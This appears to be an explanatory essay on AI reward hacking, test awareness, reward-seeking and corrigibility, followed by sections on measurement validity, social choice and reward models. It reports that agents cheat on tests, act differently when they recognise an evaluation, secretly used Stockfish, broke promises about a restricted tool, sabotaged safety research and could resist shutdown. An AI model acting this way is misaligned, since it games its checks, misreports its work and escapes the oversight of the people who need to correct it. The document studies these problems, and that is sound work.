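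AISI's July results cover older models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of 475 runs in which each model cheated: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of about two or three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models is uncertain. Cheating rates did not rise or fall with capability, and AISI concludes that training details matter as well as capability.

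The two sets of results, about 10% in July and a few per cent in December, can't be read as progress because they have no model in common, and AISI tested hacking tasks while Gray Swan tested ordinary ones. Even two tests of the same models can disagree. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%, but Gray Swan found the same rate for both.

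User reports show that agents game their measures outside tests, but not how often. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified them, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident.

### Agents that recognise a test

These rates apply outside tests only if the agent behaves the same way there. In November 2026, peralice added a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour to the start of a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

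If Fable 5.2 recognised half the tasks in a benchmark as tests, and cheated at these two rates, the benchmark would show a cheating rate of about 20%. The rate in real work might be even higher than 34%, because the model may have suspected a test in some runs without the extra line. The line may instead have worked as a reminder to behave well, which would be less worrying. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

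Anthropic's own audits point to the same difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs, in 43% of audit transcripts, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for it.

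### When the instructions are ambiguous

A cheating rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as cheating. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The deletion freed up space, but whether it was gaming, carelessness or a poor reading of the request depends partly on what the instructions implied.

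*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested how much the prompt's wording matters by repeating an earlier chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told the model it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. In all 20 games the model secretly used Stockfish, a very strong chess program. It won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned Stockfish in its final answer.

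Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the prompt asked about the model's "own reasoning" instead, it used Stockfish in only one game out of ten, and lost the other nine. Hoang had searched 41 versions of the prompt for ones that worked, which favours lucky results, but the ten games were played after the search. Ten games leave the true rate of Stockfish use very uncertain, though it is clearly far below the original 20 out of 20.

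Hoang concludes that evaluators should distinguish agents that fail to infer an unstated rule from agents that deliberately break a stated one. In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that an agent is dangerous if it needs such precise instructions. An experimenter can try 41 wordings to see which works, but a user has to know in advance that the agent will do what they meant.

The two positions are compatible. Hoang's results weaken the charge that the model knowingly broke a rule, although its failure to mention Stockfish still needs explaining. Long is concerned with whether people can rely on the agent, and an honest misunderstanding can damage that reliance as much as a deliberate breach. AISI similarly uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. An evaluator can address both concerns by running an ambiguous and an explicit version of each task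 and reporting the rate of cheating on each.

### A correct reward can teach the wrong goal

A designer who finds no gaming may still have trained an agent with the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known example in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned just as much. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

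If the coin is worth 10, both "find the coin" and "run right" earn 10 on every training level, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Testing on hidden levels with the coin in the usual place would not distinguish them either. Moving the coin reveals that the agent learned to run right, because it runs past the coin. This failure lowers the agent's score, whereas an agent that games a faulty reward keeps scoring well.

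Højmark and colleagues describe a second case, in which a program learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. The usual remedy is to train on a wider range of examples, with coins in other places and more varied X-rays. To choose those examples, the designer has to guess which accidental patterns the agent might have picked up.

### Gaming a score and wanting the score

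In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. A cleaning robot might learn to approach dirt and pick it up, with no notion that a reward exists. It would have no particular reason to tamper with the counter that records its reward, unless it had happened to do so during training and been reinforced for it.

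Gaming a score is different from seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has learned always to skip difficult software tests. It games its score out of habit, without reasoning about the reward. A reward-seeking model, as the paper defines it, represents its grader (the process that scores it) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

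For that reason, watching behaviour under an accurate grader cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that does what its developers intend. Stating a false preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably either, because some models recognise the trap. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through further training instead. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

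gap = rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards completion − rate when the grader rewards honesty

It matters that the articles set the grader's taste against the leadership's. If they described only the grader's taste, the model might change its behaviour because it thought everybody shared that taste, or because the articles had brought the subject to mind.

One test used checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. In the test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading the first set of articles and 9% after reading the second, a gap of 78 points. An earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any articles,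 so most of its gap came from the second set, which made it believe that the grader wanted honesty.

The method distinguished the open model gpt-oss-120b from a version that another group had trained to cheat. On a coding-style test, the average gap was 86 points for the version trained to cheat and 33 for the original. The o3 checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so their rates do not describe the released o3 model.

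These results make Turner's argument less reassuring for designers. Reward need not become a model's goal, but a language model's pretraining text already describes graders, and o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about them as training continued. Widening the range of training tasks may not help as it does in the coin example, because a model that correctly infers what each new grader rewards will score well on every task, and training will not discourage it from doing so.

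How a model behaves when the grader is absent depends on why it sought the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake has nothing to aim for, while one that sought approval to avoid being modified can start to pursue its other goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first kind the better description of current models, though there is probably a continuous range between the two.

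### How learned cheating spreads

Training that rewards cheating on one kind of task can affect behaviour on different ones. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks used in the company's real training. The model also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and pretend to share its developers' values, though nobody had trained it to do these things. This misbehaviour increased at about the point when the model learned to cheat. InternetUA reports that a further Anthropic study, in August 2026, found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

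How cheating was framed during training made a large difference. If the instructions present a shortcut as acceptable, taking it is no longer disobedient, so the model is less likely to learn disobedience in general. Developers call this technique inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can leave undesirable behaviour.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar effect on a smaller scale. Training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so part of the increase may come from the model recognising the format.

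Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When those agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier cheat.

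Detecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. When Vaid changed only the label from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied the cheat, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Designers who run agents in teams should remove a detected cheat from the shared record before other agents read it, because a cheat marked as wrong still shows them how it works.

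## Values that resist being scored

Better design and closer monitoring can fix many bad scores, but some critics argue that values such as fairness, friendship or a good education would be poor targets no matter how carefully they were scored. Their arguments concern measurement, the comparison of very different goods, disagreement between people, and changes in what people value. Some of these arguments rule out only crude scores, while others would rule out any assignment of numbers.

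### Whether a score measures the right thing

Nobody can observe fairness, learning or wellbeing directly. Social scientists call such things constructs, and infer them from what they can observe, such as test results or survey answers. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harms of automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing has changed. One measure of teaching, based on pupils' test scores, rated an experienced New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so it was probably unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A tape measure is very reliable for measuring height but is not a valid measure of intelligence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models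 used as judges, links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss programs in the United States that are meant to find the patients with complex illnesses who most need extra care. Many of these programs predict each patient's future costs instead, because costs are much easier to measure than needs. The table applies the seven aspects of construct validity to this use of costs in place of needs.

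| Aspect | Question | Costs as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, since very ill people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, costs also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Agreement with other cost-based scores would prove little, because they share the flaw |
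| Discriminant | Does it track something it should not? | Yes, only 18% of the patients one program chose were Black, despite the worse average health of Black Americans |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Poorly, since Black and white patients with similar scores differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-established findings about the construct? | It would tend to hide known racial differences in health |
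| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | People with poor access to care get less extra help |

Suppose two patients each need ten treatments at $1,000 each, but one lives far from a clinic and gets only six. Their costs are $10,000 and $6,000. If the second patient always gets 60% of the treatment they need, their costs would match the first patient's only if they needed about 17 treatments. Cost therefore understates the second patient's need, and a more accurate prediction of cost would reproduce that error more closely.

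A designer can apply the same tests to engagement, such as the time people spend using an app. Engagement rises when people find an app useful, but also when they find it hard to stop using. In the opinion piece *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI companies risk repeating the mistakes of social media by training models on user approval and engagement. A designer could test this claim by asking heavy users a month later whether they were glad to have spent the time, and comparing their answers with the engagement score.

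The best reply to the measurement argument is that people can improve measures and combine them. The care programs could use records of patients' health instead of their costs. A measure of social and economic status can include wealth, education and occupation as well as income, so that it does not classify a rich artist with a low income as poor. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so their argument rules out trusting an untested score but still allows scoring.

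Some constructs, such as fairness, can't be measured until someone decides what they mean. Suppose a hospital has 100 places for two groups of equal size, and 70 of the 100 sickest patients belong to one group. Giving the places to the sickest patients splits the places 70 to 30, while giving each group an equal share splits them 50 to 50. The hospital can measure either kind of fairness precisely, but no measurement shows which one it should choose. Jacobs and Wallach warn that treating such a disagreement as a technical question makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

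### The small-improvement argument

Combining measures also requires weights, and some philosophers doubt that the right weights always exist. Joseph Raz describes a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were, any slight improvement to one would settle the choice, and it does not seem to. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) makes the same argument with careers in law and philosophy. An extra $1,000 in salary improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the career in philosophy.

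Suppose a number v measures how good each of Raz's careers is. If neither is better, the two numbers must be equal, and then:

v(law) = v(music)

v(law + $1,000) > v(law)

v(law + $1,000) > v(music)

The last line contradicts the judgement that the extra money does not settle the choice. Other numbers would not help, because numerical scores always satisfy the completeness axiom, which says that either one option is better or the two are equal. As Abel and colleagues note, the mathematician Robert Aumann criticised this axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of people. If the judgements about the careers are correct, no single score can represent them, however carefully it is designed.

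One reply is that a correct ranking exists but people do not know it. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person who has tasted both can judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they could be missing. This answer is weaker for careers, because people cannot try both lives and compare them.

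John Broome replies that the comparison is vague rather than absent. "Better" may have borderline cases, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after their hairs are counted. On this view, it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Broome's main argument relies on a controversial principle about comparisons, to which several philosophers have found counterexamples. But the careers example does not prove him wrong. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that such examples cannot distinguish options that are truly incomparable from options whose comparison is vague.

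Chang offers a third view, that the options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Designers do not have to settle this dispute before choosing a score. They can keep looking for the right number if the ranking is merely unknown, but there is no uniquely correct number to find if the options are vague, incomparable or on a par.

### What a designer can use instead of one number

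A range of weights can represent judgements that a single number cannot. Suppose law scores 8 for income and 3 for creativity, while music scores 3 and 8. The designer lets the weight on income vary from 0.4 to 0.6, gives creativity the remaining weight, and counts one career as better only if it has the higher total at every weight in that range.

| Career | Total with income weighted 0.4 | Total with income weighted 0.6 |
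|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law with a slightly higher salary (income score 8.1) | 5.04 | 6.06 |
| Music | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Law with the higher salary is better than law with the original salary, but neither is better than music. A large enough raise would still make law the better choice, because law scores higher than music at every weight in the range once its income score exceeds 10.5. The range also fits Broome's view, if each weight is an acceptable way to make "better" precise.

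*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent with incomplete preferences can defend itself against exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, the agent could swap law for music, since neither is better, and then swap music for a slightly worse legal career for the same reason, which would leave it worse off than it started. With the rule, it would refuse the second swap.

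Another objection is that every choice implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone states it. The US Department of Transportation states one when it values a statistical life at $11.6 million. Refusing to set such a value can lead to more deaths. If one safety project saves a life for every $4 million and another for every $20 million, a department that spends $20 million on the second saves one life instead of five.

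This is a strong argument for adopting a common scale in public spending, but it does not show that the scale existed before anyone adopted it. A choice shows what somebody gave up, but not that the alternative was worse, and a department that chose $10 million might have been just as reasonable.

Raz also argues that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. Many people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, these people need not think companionship is worth more than money. They may believe that the two cannot be compared, and that belief is part of what makes such a relationship possible. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. If Raz is right, though, any exchange rate between money and companionship, however high, would misrepresent the relationship.

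An agent can still choose well using a score that doesn't describe people's values faithfully. If law and music are both acceptable careers, an agent that scores them 5.5 and 5.4 will choose an acceptable one. The danger is greater when the agent advises people, because it might steer thousands of undecided users towards law over a difference of 0.1 that none of them would recognise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would instead remain neutral about which option is best and help each person make an informed choice.

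### Arrow's theorem

Even if each person could rank every option, a designer would still have to combine the rankings of people who disagree. Economists and political scientists study this problem under the name of social choice. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered four conditions that a method of combining rankings might meet:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive, so it contains no gaps or cycles.
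- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on their views of other options. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that, with at least three options, the only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences.

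*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majority voting on each pair meets the unanimity and independence conditions, but here it produces a cycle. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three well-known methods break the cycle in different ways:

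- The Borda count gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B.
- Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's win over B, which leaves B first, C second and A last.

All three methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem shows that no score based only on rankings can meet all four conditions without a dictator, so somebody has to decide which condition to relax. The theorem still allows scores that relax one, such as the Borda count.

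Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 people prefer A by 1 unit each, and 40 prefer B by 10 units each. A wins the vote, but B would provide 340 more units of benefit in total. Arrow's framework cannot take account of this because it has no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a much more favourable result for scoring. He assumed that each person's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. He also assumed that society respects unanimous preferences. Under these conditions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

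U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for outcome x, and the weights wᵢ are the same for every outcome. Roughly, unanimity makes society's utility depend on the individuals' utilities, and the axioms make a gamble's utility the average of the utilities of its possible results. A weighted sum satisfies both requirements. People must also agree on the probabilities of the outcomes.

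The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ana wants a library and Ben wants a playground. With equal weights, the projects tie if each person gives their favourite a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 changes none of his preferences, even between gambles, but the playground then wins by 10 to 1. Choosing a scale therefore means deciding how Ben's gain compares with Ana's. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society, but that person would still need a common scale for everyone's utility.

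A weighted sum also ignores how benefits are spread. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2. Someone who cares about equality might instead multiply the utilities of one person from each half, which favours the first answer by 4 to 3.

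Harsanyi's theorem supports a single objective only if each person's preferences are complete and people accept some way of comparing one person's preferences with another's. If the small-improvement argument is right about even one person, the completeness assumption fails.

### How reward models combine disagreements

Developers already combine many people's judgements when they fit a reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons and no restriction on its scores, ranks answers by a version of the Borda count. An answer's place depends on how often people prefer it to another answer drawn at random.

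Ranking answers by their average win rate makes the ranking sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, so A ranks first. Someone then adds B′, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, for an average of 70%, and moves into first place. This could easily happen because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Giving less weight to answers with many near-copies can correct the problem, but the designer then has to define how to measure similarity between answers.

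Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because one set of parameters determines all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models of this kind can rank one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second. This can happen because training optimises the overall fit, which may mean getting a unanimous comparison wrong to fit others more closely. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

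A single round of comparisons cannot distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who firmly disagree with each other. Asking each person twice would help, because indifferent people would often change their answer, while people with strong preferences would usually repeat it. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, so a designer could then choose an objective that gives weight to equality.

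Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should openly choose how to combine people's judgments instead of leaving it to the training process. They suggest asking several people to rank the same answers, combining the rankings with a stated voting rule, and then fitting the reward model to the result. The rule also affects whether people have a reason to exaggerate. If three raters honestly give an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first rater can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

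A designer can also avoid producing a single ranking. One method is to treat the choice as a game and find a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. For the 23 voters, this mixture selects A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model's policy, without first turning people's comparisons into scores.

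### Reasons, roles and changing preferences

Social choice usually starts from preferences people already have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it therefore starts too late, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Suppose two travellers both prefer the train to the plane, one because of carbon emissions and the other out of fear of flying. Their choices are the same until an airline introduces a clean fuel. A reward fitted only to their past choices would give no basis for predicting that the first traveller might now fly and the second would not.

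Preferences also depend on a person's role and the question they are asked. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. Their answers are evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether they think the model should produce the stories once they consider the law and the authors' interests. Raters who judge which answer is more helpful also apply a standard for good answers, which may differ from what they want for themselves.

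People revise their preferences too. If somebody changes their mind after learning a fact, an agent can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. This does not help when a person learns to love difficult music through years of practice, or stops wanting an education because nobody around them can get one. More information does not explain either change, so it cannot settle whether the agent should serve the old preferences or the new ones. An agent scored on the user's later satisfaction could also do well by making the user easier to please.

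The natural reply is to add context to the objective. Instead of a reward R(s) for each state s, the designer can use R(s, c), where the context c includes the user's role and current request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this can work well for a system with a limited job. For instance, people usually know how to trade price against quality when they buy groceries.

If a more general agent adds up its rewards across contexts, it has a reason to steer users towards contexts with higher rewards, even when the reward in each context is correct. For example, if it can get 10 for booking a holiday but only 4 for helping with a difficult essay, it gains 6 by persuading the user to plan a holiday instead. The designer could try to balance the rewards so that no context offers a higher reward than another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the agent preferences only between outcomes with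 the same sequence of contexts, so that it has no reason to prefer holidays to essays. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

The argument from changing values rules out treating a simple score of someone's current preferences as a permanent guide to what they value. It does not rule out every score, because a utility function that took a person's entire history as input could represent almost any pattern of behaviour. However, a function that merely rewarded whatever the person had already done would be useless for deciding what to do next.

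### Value capture

A score can change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, often a number, from their surroundings. Suppose a person joins a reading app because they love novels, and the app counts the books they finish. After a year they choose short books to raise the count and feel disappointed when it falls.

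Value capture can make a bad measure look valid. Before a reading app starts counting the books people finish, that number might have little to do with how satisfied they are with their reading. Afterwards the two might match closely, because readers have started to judge themselves by the count. A designer who checked the count against users' satisfaction would think the measure had improved, although only the readers had changed.

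People sometimes benefit from adopting a metric. A runner may start timing laps to get fit, discover that they love racing, and be glad of the change. A richer score could include how people feel about such changes, but their later approval is weak evidence if the metric has also altered the standards they judge by. A survey of current users alone could not distinguish readers who have found something new to enjoy from those who have forgotten what they used to enjoy. The designer can instead ask people what they want from reading before showing them any numbers, and ask again after some time without them.

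## Guiding agents without a fixed target

When no score seems good enough to maximise, a designer can try to avoid giving the agent a final objective. The designer can leave the objective uncertain, so that the agent has to keep learning it from people. The designer can also judge the agent's actions instead of their results, or describe good conduct in prose and train the agent to apply it. All these methods still depend on a proxy, though it is often harder to spot than a reward formula.

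### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who both try to maximise the person's utility. Only the person knows what she wants, and she can't write it down as a formula, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very simple game of this kind to study when a robot would let somebody turn it off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist, because being turned off would stop it from achieving that objective.

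The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It has three options:

- carry out the plan at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0)

Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −10 with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as switching off. If the person knows which value is correct, deferring to her is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because she stops the plan only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting at once or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

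The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if the person is informed. If she pressed the switch whenever a coin landed heads, deferring would be worth 0, since the coin is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one. The robot would then have no reason to preserve the switch. The 5 points from deferring come entirely from the information in her decision.

### When deference fades

The benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can become negative if the person makes mistakes.

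| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to someone who is always right | Value of deferring to someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If p is the probability that the plan is good and e is the person's error rate, acting alone is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). The robot therefore defers only when e is smaller than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to make a mistake than the plan is to be bad.

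Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a large red off switch. But a robot makes the same calculation whether or not its confidence is justified. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance that the plan is good when the correct figure is 50%. It will act alone, expecting 9.8 points, but will average 0, whereas deferring to the person with a 5% error rate would average 4.5. People therefore risk losing the off switch when the robot is overconfident, which is when they most need it.

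Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that mistakes in a robot's model of what people might want can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose a designer gives a gardening robot a list of possible objectives, none of which includes keeping the neighbour's cat safe. If the owner tries to switch the robot off to save the cat, the robot can't explain her action using any objective on the list. It may conclude that she has made a mistake and carry on.

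Part of the reply is that a robot can have a reason to defer even after it has learned exactly what the person values, because she may know a fact that it does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct. This would solve the problem in the example above, where the robot should have been 50% confident. For the gardening robot, the designer would also have to notice that the list was incomplete.

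Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can also make it less useful. In simulations of a robot sold to unknown customers, its average value was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. For instance, an assistant that ignores most of what it knows about a user's taste may propose the wrong restaurant out of twenty, and the user can only reject the suggestion.

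The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

This approach uses the robot's starting beliefs as the proxy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by drawing the plan's value at random from a probability distribution. In practice, a designer has to supply that distribution and a model of how often people make mistakes.

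### Imitation and approval

Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes from objectives that evaluate actions directly. With an outcome-based objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but a capable agent may choose an extreme strategy from the vast range available to it. Objectives that evaluate actions remove much of this risk, and the paper's information bound does not apply to them.

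Imitation is the simplest example. The training score is the average of log π(a|s), where a is the action that a person took in state s. Suppose doctors who see a certain set of symptoms prescribe drug A 70% of the time and drug B 30% of the time. The policy with the best score does the same, even if drug B works better. It also gives a probability close to zero to treatments that no doctor prescribes, including both dangerous ones that no doctor would consider and excellent ones that no doctor has thought of.

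The recorded actions are the proxy, so an agent that imitates them also learns the doctors' bad habits. It has little guidance in situations the records do not cover, and one unusual mistake can put it in such a situation.

Approval lets an agent go somewhat further. The agent proposes an action, and a supervisor scores it on its merits before anyone sees the result. A reward for fewer outages encourages the electricity-grid agent to loosen its shutdown thresholds, but an engineer who reads the proposal can give it a low score.

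The training method has to tie each score to the action it was given for. If the agent maximises its total approval over a month, it can gain by making the engineer easier to please, perhaps by sending her so many proposals that she stops reading them closely. With a discount factor of 0, only the score for the current proposal counts, so training does not reward attempts to influence later scores, although it can still reward a proposal that sounds better than it is.

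The engineer's forecast now replaces the action's true value. Suppose an unfamiliar design is worth 9 and a conventional one is worth 6, but she doesn't understand the unfamiliar one and scores it 4. The agent will propose the conventional design and lose 3 points. It could learn to explain the better design more clearly, but the same skill would help it persuade her to accept a bad one. She may also approve fifty small changes that are each harmless but together disable a safety system.

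### Penalties for side effects

A third method keeps the reward for the outcome but subtracts a penalty for changing other things:

reward for the task − λ × d(what happened, baseline)

Here d measures how different the world is from some baseline, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 10 for a fast route that breaks a vase and 9 for a slower route that does not. A penalty of 2 for breaking the vase lowers the fast route's score to 8, so the slower route is better. If d covers every object in the room, the designer does not have to name the vase, which reduces the problem of omitted attributes.

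The choice of baseline can create new loopholes. Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 5 for closing a window when it starts to rain. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, rain would have soaked the carpet, so a dry carpet counts as a side effect. With a penalty of 3 for that difference, closing the window earns only 2. The robot can get the full 5 by closing the window and then pouring a bucket of water over the carpet.

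Comparing the room with its original condition removes the reason to wet the carpet, but it gives the robot a reason to undo other people's changes. For example, if the family moves the sofa, the robot can reduce its penalty by moving it back.

The penalty also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones unless the designer builds that judgement into d. Curing a common disease would change millions of lives, so a strict penalty on all large changes would discourage it. A designer who exempts beneficial changes has to define what counts as beneficial, and so faces the original problem again.

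### Values written as prose

Written principles can express distinctions that are hard to put in a formula. OpenAI has published several versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The main part of the *Model Spec* (2025) gives direct instructions to the model, with separate commentary for human readers. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

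The principles in OpenAI's Model Spec have different degrees of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that only the Spec can set root-level rules, that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can override. One root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The new version of the Spec moved the general principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level.

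OpenAI wants the model to avoid two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which makes the model least useful in cases that nobody foresaw. The other is replacing the person's judgement with its own, as a model does when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the Spec's example, a user who asks the model to send an angry email might later regret it. Like the robot that proposes its plan and waits, the model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

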